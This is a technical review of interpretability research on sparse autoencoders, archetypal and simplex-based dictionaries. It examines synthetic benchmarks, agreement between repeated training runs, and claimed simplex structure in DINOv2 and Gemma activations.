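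The 48 shapes occupy about 126 dimensions, so their subspaces fit into the 128-dimensional space while remaining linearly independent. A network with far more features than dimensions would be a harder problem. The benchmark also barely tests simplex recovery, since the line segment is the only simplex among the eight types. Bhalla and colleagues trained only direction dictionaries because of their lemma on point dictionaries.

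### An encoder that projects onto a simplex

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested a point dictionary called SpaDE. It gives each atom i a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and computes the code of an activation x as

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₘ‖²).

Sparsemax returns the point closest to the scores in the simplex, the set of nonnegative weights that sum to one. It subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the amount chosen so that the weights sum to one. Unlike softmax, it can produce exact zeros, so an activation can use one atom or many, depending on how many prototypes are near it.

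Hindupur and colleagues first generated clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Some were close to the origin, and no straight line could separate them from the others. The researchers scored atoms by F1, which reaches 1 only when an atom responds to every sample of a concept and to nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which use linear thresholds, scored 1 on a linearly separable concept but at most 0.5 on one that was not. SpaDE's best atoms scored 1 on both, though SpaDE also split one concept into two groups.

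A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters themselves varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if their fixed number of active atoms exceeded the cluster's dimension. SpaDE used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best atoms picked out parts of speech perfectly.

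Each sample in all these tests belonged to only one concept, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. The results show that distance can separate clustered concepts better than direction can, but they don't show whether SpaDE recovers each concept's share in a mixture.

Those shares depend on λ. Suppose two prototypes lie one unit apart, and x is 60% the first and 40% the second. Its squared distances to them are 0.16 and 0.36. At λ = 1 the code is 60% and 40%, at λ = 3 it is 80% and 20%, and at λ = 5 it is 100% and 0%. A sparse SpaDE code is therefore not evidence that an activation is pure, because the same mixture can look pure at a higher λ.

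### A parent concept and its children

When concepts form a hierarchy, an SAE may represent a whole family, such as apple, banana and pear, with a single atom for fruit. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive when this gives a lower loss. Their synthetic data has a parent direction v and K children. Child i is the vector uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is the child's own direction and α is its strength. The directions v and rᵢ are all perpendicular unit vectors. Each child is present with a fixed probability, and a sample is the sum of the vectors uᵢ for the children present.

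The cost of a code is its squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active atom. If k children are present, representing each one separately costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the parent atom costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent atom is therefore at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

With three children present and α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.375. The calculation is exact but compares only two ways of coding the data.

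The result for archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must lie in the hull of the data, is a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues assume that no average of samples can equal a pure child, so every child atom contains traces of the other children. They estimate the extra error this causes and obtain a lower threshold,

λ ≥ α²k(1 − k/K)/(k − 1).

In the same example with K = 8, it falls from 0.375 to 0.234. If this account is right, archetypal SAEs merge families more readily, especially small ones.

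The assumption conflicts with how the experiments generated their data. Each child was present with probability 0.3, so with eight children, about 490 of every 20,000 samples would contain a given child and no other. The pure child is therefore itself a sample and lies inside the hull. Pure samples become rare only in large families, where the heuristic predicts that the threshold hardly moves. It predicts the largest shift for small families, where the data constraint should do the least harm.

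Zhang and colleagues first compared the two costs on 20,000 samples in each of 30 settings. The value of λ at which the parent atom had the lower cost on half the relevant samples was within 5.3% of the exact formula in every setting. This confirms the calculation but involves no trained SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs, the change came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children.

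They also report that archetypal training lowered the threshold on artificial data, as the heuristic predicts. The direction of this shift supports the idea that archetypal SAEs merge families sooner, but it doesn't validate the formula, because other causes could also lower the threshold.

On activations from the language model Pythia-160m, all test words in the same family had the same most active atom in the archetypal SAE. By this measure, the SAE merged families completely, but the measure would give the same result if a single atom were the most active for every word in the language. The measure had already failed a preregistered test on an ordinary SAE, where Zhang and colleagues predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and the amount of merging but found +0.41. They traced most of the discrepancy to family size, because words in a small family are more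 likely to share a top atom by chance.

They then developed a measure based on the directions of the atoms. On families they had not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, both in the predicted direction. These results concern ordinary TopK SAEs, so they are not evidence that the archetypal formula works.

### The choice of generator

A fair test compares a method's output with the smallest model that generates the data, which may not be the model the experimenter used. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Suppose an experimenter replaces one state of Mess3 with two identical copies that the process enters equally often. The model now has four states, but its sequences have the same statistics as before. An observer always gives the two copies equal probability, so the beliefs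 still lie in a triangle. A method that returned three corners would be right, although an experimenter expecting four would count it as a failure.

Results also depend on the choice of score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, pairs atoms with true directions and averages their cosine similarity, and separately counts how many atoms track a unique feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its amount in each sample. It cites work in which the number of active atoms that gave the best directions differed from the number that best reproduced when features were present.

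The survey also describes a harder synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The features form hierarchies, occur together and differ greatly in frequency. SAEs with only 4,096 dictionary atoms improved their reconstructions by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, without recovering the directions themselves.

In each of these experiments, the experimenter chose how to generate the data, and so knew the true structure but also determined which assumptions held. SpaDE, which compares distances, was tested on artificial concepts that formed separate clusters. Levinson searched for simplexes in a network trained partly on data from processes with simplex-shaped beliefs. Success under these conditions shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. Failure under such favourable conditions is harder to dismiss, as when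 Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the true directions in data made of sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure that SAEs assume.

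## Repeated training runs: does keeping atoms inside the data's hull make them reliable?

Nobody knows the true features of a trained model, so researchers often retrain an SAE from different random starting weights and check whether the same atoms recur.

### How many atoms come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on an MLP layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired the atoms of two runs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and did the same with the encoder's vectors, which determine when each atom is active. They counted an atom as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42%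 of the atoms passed, and 30% passed for an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

The share of atoms without a partner fell only slowly as more runs were compared. Across nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a given run still had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but the atom's similarity to its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10.

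Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms for TopK SAEs on the same model. This isn't comparable with the 42%, which is a share of atoms. If 42% of atoms matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.5, the average similarity would be 0.69. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms, studied a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their runs probably did agree more.

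Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 copies of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 activations. For each atom in one copy, they found the share of the other 95 copies that contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. About 52% of atoms were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other copies), and another 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

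As a control, the same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Agreement between runs fell sharply, but the automatically generated labels still scored well. Agreement therefore depends on something the model has learned, and measuring it can reveal a failure that isn't apparent from plausible labels.

The studies conflict over which type of SAE is most consistent across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on large coefficients agree more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In their study, 81% of the ReLU SAE's atoms were stable, but it explained 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89%. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. In their experiment, many of the ReLU SAE's atoms were almost never active, which lowered its average consistency.

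### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the training objective, which is nonconvex and has many local optima. If they are right, at least some runs failed to find the best dictionary. But runs can also disagree when training succeeds, if several dictionaries are equally good.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an example of this kind of ambiguity. They generated 32-dimensional samples, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100. Of the 100 features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly on every run. Atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was consistent across runs. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the conditions for unique sparse codes do not hold for those 20 features.

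Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms of different runs occupied much the same subspace. But its effective dimension was 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. That subspace has far more dimensions than a plane, so the runs' agreement on it is little evidence of which features it contains. They acknowledge that their example shows one way instability can arise, and that real models may also have other causes.

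Spare atoms also make runs disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on artificial data made from 80 features. The best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had found the features, but the 80 leftover atoms could differ from run to run. With 80 atoms for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

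With the right number of atoms, recovery can be almost complete. In a small test with 16 features, three active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the ground truth. Song and colleagues connect this to a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary from a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² sparse codes, where m is the number of atoms, k is the number active at once and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. For this test, that is 940,800 codes, and the researchers used only 50,000 samples. Recovery needed far fewer samples than the theorem's count, but the theorem did not guarantee the result.

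Rare atoms are less consistent across runs than common ones. On Pythia-160M, matched atoms that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Allowing more active atoms also reduces agreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80, the share of unstable atoms rose from 5% to 12%. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), agreement stayed near zero with 256 active atoms, no matter how long training lasted. The same study found that six statistics from a single run can often predict which atoms will recur, without training a second SAE. With 64 active atoms, these statistics ranked a recurring atom above a non-recurring one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone.

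Losing the unstable atoms may do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable atoms for every stable one, which more than made up for unstable atoms being active less than half as often. Deleting the stable atoms still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Delisle and Tan found that the most influential atoms for GPT-2 rarely recur. The two results are compatible because Delisle and Tan's finding concerns a few extreme atoms, while Gerasimov and colleagues deleted large random groups.

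### Building atoms from data points

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE as a remedy for instability. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions that no activation takes. They suspected that this freedom lets atoms drift differently on each run, so they restricted atoms to the convex hull of the data:

1. Group the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm. The average of each cluster is its centroid. Store the centroids c₁, …, cₙ as the rows of a matrix C, which stays fixed.
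2. Define each atom as a weighted average of centroids, dₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼcⱼ, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In matrix form, this is D = WC.
3. Train W together with the encoder. At every step, replace negative weights with zero and rescale each row of W so that it sums to one.
4. In the relaxed version, also learn an offset for each atom, so that D = WC + Λ. A limit δ on the length of each row of Λ keeps the atoms close to the hull.

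Building atoms directly from hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so the researchers used 32,000 centroids for the ImageNet photographs. These averages lie inside the data's hull and generally miss its extreme points, which is why the relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outward.

This method constrains the atoms but not the codes. Unlike archetypal analysis, it does not require the coefficients for each activation to sum to one, so they are not mixture proportions. Training also does not involve finding pure samples or minimising a volume. The method is therefore not unmixing, and the unmixing theorems do not apply to it.

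Fel and colleagues prove a stability bound of their own. If two data matrices A and A′ differ by at most ε, then two archetypal dictionaries of k atoms built from them satisfy

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k · ε + 2√k · min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖).

When two runs use identical data, ε is zero but the second term remains. That term is at least as large as the distance between any two sets of k points in the hull, so the bound holds even if the runs return completely different dictionaries.

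The hull constraint is even weaker if the analyst first subtracts the mean of the data, which puts the origin inside the hull. If the centroids also span the space, the hull then contains short vectors in every direction, so the constraint limits how long the atoms can be but does not exclude any direction. An SAE can compensate for a short atom with a large coefficient.

### What archetypal SAEs achieved

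Fel and colleagues compared methods on the image model DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. They measured agreement across four runs as the average cosine similarity of matched atoms. Semi-NMF and convex-NMF are older factorisation methods that allow negative activations, and convex-NMF also builds its atoms from data points. The last column shows how accurately single coefficients detected the objects in their four-object collages.

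| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 81% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 83% |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 76% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE matched the reconstruction quality of an ordinary SAE, and its repeated runs agreed as closely as those of the older methods. On collages, both archetypal versions scored 94–96% across four image models, while TopK SAEs scored 81–83%.

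The collage scores look high partly because most objects are absent from most images. Each collage's four objects come from a set of 9 to 20 kinds. If all four differ, a coefficient that never detects anything would score 56% with nine kinds and 80% with 20. Convex-NMF also builds its atoms from data and had the highest agreement in the comparison, but its 76% may be little better than detecting nothing. The archetypal SAEs clearly did better than this baseline.

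The collage result does not depend on comparing runs, so it would hold even if the stability claim failed. It shows that coefficients can detect gems, but a coefficient can reliably signal a gem without its atom being the vector for that gem. Every image contains four objects, so none is a pure sample. The researchers also set the number of atoms to the true number of kinds, which an analyst of a real model would not know.

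Archetypal atoms were also closer to the weight vectors that image classifiers use to score classes. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class's weight vector and the nearest atom on ConvNeXt was 0.56 for the relaxed version and 0.17 for a TopK SAE. On ResNet, the figures were 0.62 and 0.31. Much of this gain could come from the centroids, because they are averages of similar activations and a classifier's weights for a class often point towards that class's average activation. The comparison did not include an ordinary SAE that started from the same centroids.

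### Runs that begin in the same place

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that archetypal runs agree because of how they are initialized. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom is initially one of the centroids. All the runs use the same centroids, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries.

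They therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, which means that runs that started apart have moved together. Only stabilization shows that the data and the training objective lead the runs to a common answer, because runs can also agree at the end if they started together and barely moved.

To test for stabilization, the researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M and measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from each atom to the nearest atom in another run. The archetypal runs shared the same centroids but started with different random W and offsets. The average distance between these runs fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended only about 0.17 apart, so the hull constraint had not helped the runs converge.

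A second experiment separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. It used DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits and activations from Pythia-160M. The distances below are averages over atoms matched one to one, and lower values mean more agreement.

| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
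|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary, centroids | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

An ordinary SAE initialized from the centroids was more consistent across training runs than the archetypal SAE, and its reconstruction was better. Turning off the hull constraint in the archetypal code gave exactly the same numbers as this ordinary SAE, because the two procedures are then identical.

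This is strong evidence that a shared start can produce the reported kind of agreement without the constraint. The evidence that the constraint slows convergence is weaker. If the random weights in W spread over many of the 4,096 centroids, the weighted average of those centroids is close to zero on centred data, and training must first undo the averaging. A fairer test would start each run from a different set of centroids.

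In the 50-million-token experiment, the distance between archetypal runs with the same starting point stayed at about zero. In the second experiment, such runs ended 0.170 apart on the same language model. The experiments used different texts, training lengths and distance measures, and the paper does not identify which of these caused the gap.

Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they took their settings from the reference code without searching for better ones, and that they tested one class of images and one layer of one language model. Longer training might change the ranking of the methods. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

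### Similarity measured from a distant origin

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection concerns cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, any two atoms near the data will have high cosine similarity.

If we add an offset of length three to two perpendicular vectors of length one, and the offset is perpendicular to both, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9 even though the difference between them stays the same. The effect was smaller in real activations, where the average similarity between different centroids was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia-160M. Subtracting the mean of the activations brought both close to zero.

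Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would have removed the offset. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. Brzozowski and Chung centred the data in their own experiments, so their results on initialization do not depend on whether Fel and colleagues removed the offset.

The offset probably explains only a small part of the 0.93 that Fel and colleagues reported. For atoms of length one, the average similarity within a dictionary cannot exceed one divided by its stable rank, which measures how evenly the atoms spread across directions. The archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of 5.9, so its average similarity was at most 0.17. A shared component of that size would raise a score of 0.54 to only about 0.62. The shared starting point more likely explains most of the difference.

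### What agreement can establish

If the data determine the features uniquely and training finds them, separate runs must agree, so disagreement shows that at least one of these conditions fails. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If an atom in one run has no counterpart within that angle in another run, no true feature can lie within 23° of both that atom and any atom in the other run. Either the atom is not within 23° of a true feature, or the other run missed the feature it is close to.

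This reasoning applies to individual atoms. Average agreement across runs can be low even when recovery succeeds, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with 80 spare atoms, so an analyst should check which atoms recur before rejecting a whole dictionary. If the data determine a subspace but not the directions within it, the runs need to agree only on the subspace.

Repeated runs can agree on the wrong atoms. Every successful run returns the upside-down triangle when that is the smallest triangle, and an SAE that merges related concepts into one atom could merge them the same way each time. Changing the starting point cannot reveal an error that comes from the objective or the data, because all the runs share both.

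Starting each run separately rules out the simplest source of false agreement, a shared initialization. For archetypal SAEs, each run should have its own randomly initialized encoder and its own centroids, ideally computed from a different part of the data. Recording the distance between runs throughout training would then show whether they converge.

A shared starting point is easier to justify if independent runs found its atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some of its atoms had moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions still help to reconstruct the activations.

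## Observation: simplex structure in trained models

Researchers have also looked for simplexes in trained models, where nobody knows the true features. Such a search can support three separate claims: that a simplex fits the activations, that its corners are unique, and that the model uses the coordinates. A good fit does not establish the other two claims. Emneby and colleagues showed this when they found the inflated triangles and the unused plane in a small transformer.

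### Three measurements on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues looked in the last layer of DINOv2 for signs of their Minkowski representation hypothesis, under which an activation is a sum of points from several convex regions. The model produces 261 activations of 768 numbers each for every photograph.

One measurement compares the straight line between two activations with the shortest path between them through a graph that links each activation to its nearest neighbours. The straight line soon moves far from all the data, while the graph path stays close. Fel and colleagues interpret the graph path as movement along the faces of polytopes. But the graph path would stay close to the data whatever shape the data formed, because it moves from sample to sample.

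The result for the straight line is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis could still hold if activations with different active regions form a union of several sums, which need not be convex. It could also hold if the line stays inside the set but crosses parts of it that contain few samples.

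Archetypal analysis, despite its tighter constraints, reconstructed the activations at least as accurately as an SAE did, using about ten archetypes per image.

The comparison is still unfair because each image gets its own archetypes. Ten archetypes describe an image's 261 activations, or about 26 activations per archetype. The SAE uses a single dictionary of 32,000 atoms for 1.4 million images, or more than 11,000 activations per atom. A small SAE fitted to the same image would be a fairer comparison.

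Principal component analysis of each image's activations would be even more informative. The hull of ten archetypes has at most nine dimensions, so its error cannot be lower than the error from reconstructing the activations with their mean and first nine principal components. If the archetypes' error were close to this minimum, the image's activations would be roughly simplex-shaped. If it were well above the minimum, the archetypes would fit well mostly because one image's activations vary in few dimensions. Fel and colleagues did find that a few principal components explain most of the variation within an image.

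Separate fits also cannot show that the archetypes are fixed, as the hypothesis requires. If they are, archetypes from one photograph of a rabbit should reappear in others. Fel and colleagues projected five photographs of snow leopards onto shared principal components and found that the leopards lined up. This suggests a common geometry, but this test did not compare archetypes.

The third measurement concerns which archetypes are active together. After the researchers sorted the archetypes into clusters, the joint-activity matrix showed bright blocks along the diagonal. The conference version of the study includes such blocks in its hypothesis. Sorting will produce some blocks whenever archetypes are correlated, so a shuffled control would help. A block also may not be one of the hypothesis's regions, because fitting a single set of shares to a sum of factors can return combinations such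 as "red on the left".

Fel and colleagues call these results "compatible evidence, not proof", because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. They suggest that DINOv2's training may encourage mixtures, since it converts the model's outputs into softmax weights over 128,000 learned prototypes. But a multilayer network sits between the activations and those weights, so a mixture of prototypes need not be a mixture in the activations.

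### Categories as polytopes in language models

A language model's last layer has a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the final activation. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used these token vectors to represent categories. They whitened the vectors, transforming them so that their covariance is the identity matrix. They then fitted a vector for each category, such as mammal, so that all mammal words had about the same projection onto it and other words had a projection near zero. They represented the kind of animal as the convex hull of the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish.

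The convex hull of the category vectors is provably a simplex if the model can produce every probability distribution over the categories. If three category vectors lay on a line, moving along that line could not make one category more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

For Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues fitted vectors to 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using 70% of the words in each. The remaining words had projections close to the predicted value. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, these projections fell to about zero, so the category vectors capture something about meaning.

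The simplex shape is much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, repeats the analysis with nonsense categories, each made of many unrelated words, and with random token vectors from an untrained model. Both produced simplexes. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, where up to 2,049 random points form a simplex with probability one, so four category vectors would almost certainly form one. This objection does not affect the test on held-out words, which random categories fail.

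Park and colleagues' simplexes also do not describe mixtures, because their analysis does not treat an activation as a weighted average of the category vectors. There are therefore no mixture proportions to recover. They note that their whitening method works only for the final layer.

Training a classifier can also produce a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which a classifier's final activations for each class converge on one corner of a simplex, and cites work that finds a similar structure in language models. In a fully collapsed classifier, every sample lies at a corner, so no sample is a mixture of corners.

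Some proposals use convex regions without corners. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents a concept as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space has no extreme points, so there is nothing for unmixing to recover.

### A search for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson looked for mixtures directly in layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, using the method that had found five components in a small transformer. Levinson started with a public SAE that has 16,384 atoms, about 68 of them active on an average token, and grouped the atoms by direction, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. For each cluster, Levinson summed the contributions of its active atoms at each position in a collection of web text, then fitted these sums with AANet, the neural network version of archetypal analysis, using between two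 and seven corners.

Levinson selected 13 clusters for further tests. The fit stopped improving much after three corners in 11 of them and after four in the other two. The search excluded two-cornered fits because a line segment looks the same as an ordinary linear feature.

For comparison, Levinson divided the atoms at random into groups of the same sizes and put them through the same screening. Three of these random groups passed, compared with 13 of the real clusters. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, a split at least this large in favour of the real clusters would occur about 1% of the time. But the method had formed the real clusters by grouping atoms that lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace, so the difference is good evidence of low-dimensional structure, not of simplexes.

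A cluster can also look like a simplex without containing mixtures. Suppose three atoms respond to different kinds of text and are never active together. Their contributions lie along three separate rays, and a fit with three corners can put one on each ray. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact because the atoms divide a region between them without the model representing any blend.

### Why a nonlinear fit does not determine the corners

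Levinson chose AANet because activations may lie on curved surfaces. Its encoder turns each data point into shares that sum to one, and its decoder turns the shares back into a data point. Both are nonlinear, so the uniqueness theorems for x = As no longer apply.

To see why, write the decoder as g, so that x = g(s), and let h be any continuous, invertible map from the simplex onto itself. Then define

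s′ = h(s) and g′(s′) = g(h⁻¹(s′)).

The new decoder and shares reproduce every data point exactly, and the new shares are still nonnegative and sum to one. For example, h could square each share and divide by the sum of the squares:

s′ₖ = sₖ² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²).

This turns shares of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. It leaves the corners in place, but other maps move them. For example, we can slide the triangle's boundary around until each corner reaches the middle of an edge, moving the interior smoothly with it. A pure sample then appears as an equal mix of two features.

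Pure samples don't solve this problem because they may not stay at the corners, and the minimum-volume criterion doesn't solve it because the simplex of shares has the same volume in every solution. A nonlinear decoder can even bend a triangle into a disc, so a perfect fit with three corners does not show that the data have corners.

In practice, a small network trained for a limited time will reach some of these solutions more often than others. Levinson trained each AANet from five starting points and averaged the errors. Comparing the corners from the five runs would show whether the fits agree, although they could agree because of the network's bias towards certain solutions rather than because of the data. The theorems would apply again to a linear fit of the same data, provided that the samples spread widely enough.

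*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses another method, which describes language-model activations by local regions, each with its own centre. The average distance between the learned centres was 144 when training began from random data points, 108 when it began from k-means clusters and 72 with random initialization, so the starting point affected which centres were learned.

### Do the coordinates predict the next token?

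To detect tiling artifacts, Levinson tested whether a cluster's fitted shares predict Gemma's next-token probabilities better than any single atom does. The test has four steps:

1. Collect samples near the corners of the fitted simplex, and separately from its interior.
2. Find the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most across the samples.
3. For each token, predict the log-probability by linear regression from the shares, and then from each atom alone. Score the predictions on held-out data by R², the proportion of variance explained.
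4. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the shares tend to have a higher R² than the best atom across the 50 tokens.

Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one set of samples. The percentages below show how often the shares gave the better prediction.

| Cluster | Atoms | Near the corners | In the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% (pass) | 100% (pass) |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% (pass) | 58% (pass) |
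| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% (pass) |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% (pass) |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% (pass) | 16% |
| Eight other real clusters | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% |
| Three null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% |

According to the caption of Levinson's results table, one null cluster passed in the interior, but the table's rows and the text both show that none did, so the caption is probably wrong.

Three null clusters are too few for a reliable comparison. If five of the 16 clusters passed at random, all five would be real 29% of the time. Two of the null clusters also have more atoms than any real one, which makes it harder for the shares to beat the best atom.

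Levinson reports p < 10⁻¹⁵ for several clusters, but these p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. The test reaches that level whenever the shares do better on all 50 tokens, and it assumes the tokens are independent, although their probabilities come from the same samples and the same softmax.

Tiling can also pass the test near the corners. Suppose exactly one of three atoms is active in each sample, each equally often and at a constant strength, and a token's log-probability is −3, −2 or −1 depending on which atom is active. The shares identify the active atom, so they predict the log-probability perfectly. The best single atom explains only 75% of the variance because it cannot distinguish the other two, so the shares predict better even though no sample is a mixture.

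Interior samples avoid this problem, as Levinson points out, but the comparison is still uneven because, with three corners, the shares contain two independent numbers, while each atom provides one. If two unrelated atoms each explained 20% of the variance, shares that carried both signals could explain 40%. Levinson acknowledges a similar explanation for 512_181, whose 26 atoms may combine several overlapping distinctions. A fairer test would compare the shares with the best pair of atoms, or with the first two principal components of the same data. The existing test is strict in one respect, because it lets the best atom differ from token to token.

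The nonlinear encoder may give the shares a further advantage. In 512_229, a single atom accounts for about 100% of the activity at two of the three corners, so apart from traces of other atoms, those corners can differ only in how active that atom is. Levinson's automatic labels are simple sentence structure for one corner and complex sentence structure for the other. If the shares are curved functions of the atom's activity, a linear regression on the shares can fit a curve in that activity, whereas a linear regression on the atom itself can fit only a straight line.

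Winning a fair comparison would still not show that the corners are correct, because this test, like the one on the small transformer, scores the coordinates by linear regression.

### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tested whether the coordinates affect what Gemma writes. For each pair of corners, the AANet decoder gave a direction from one to the other, which Levinson added to the activations at three strengths and for three durations. A second language model then judged whether the resulting text matched the description of the target corner.

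Eight real clusters had labels clear enough for this test, and their best scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419. The null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358, so steering does not separate the two groups. Only one real cluster, 768_596, scored above every null cluster. A real cluster would have the highest score 73% of the time by chance, because there are eight real clusters and three null ones.

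Levinson considers 768_596 the strongest case because it also passed the prediction test near the corners. Its labels suggest that the corners correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. The steering result came mainly from the third-person and first-person corners. The evaluator could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, although 8,258 of the 10,536 samples near a corner were near that one. Levinson therefore calls this corner a phantom vertex and suggests that it represents a common default state.

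The rest of the evidence fits tiling better than mixing. In the interior, the shares had an average R² of −0.003, no better than guessing the mean, while the best atom had 0.093. At least 97% of each corner's activity comes from a single atom. Separate automatic descriptions link these atoms to programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, none of which is clearly about grammatical person. The steering score may therefore show that the individual atoms influence the text, without showing that Gemma represents a blend of them.

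A more direct test would set an activation's shares to chosen values and check whether the next-token probabilities change by the predicted amounts. Emneby and colleagues could make such predictions for their small transformer because they knew the correct beliefs. Levinson concludes that confirming a belief simplex in a language model will require texts with known hidden states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent beliefs on numerical tasks, where the underlying quantities are easier to specify, and leaves ordinary language as an open problem. One way to approach that problem is to plant a known hidden variable in natural-looking text, as *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does.
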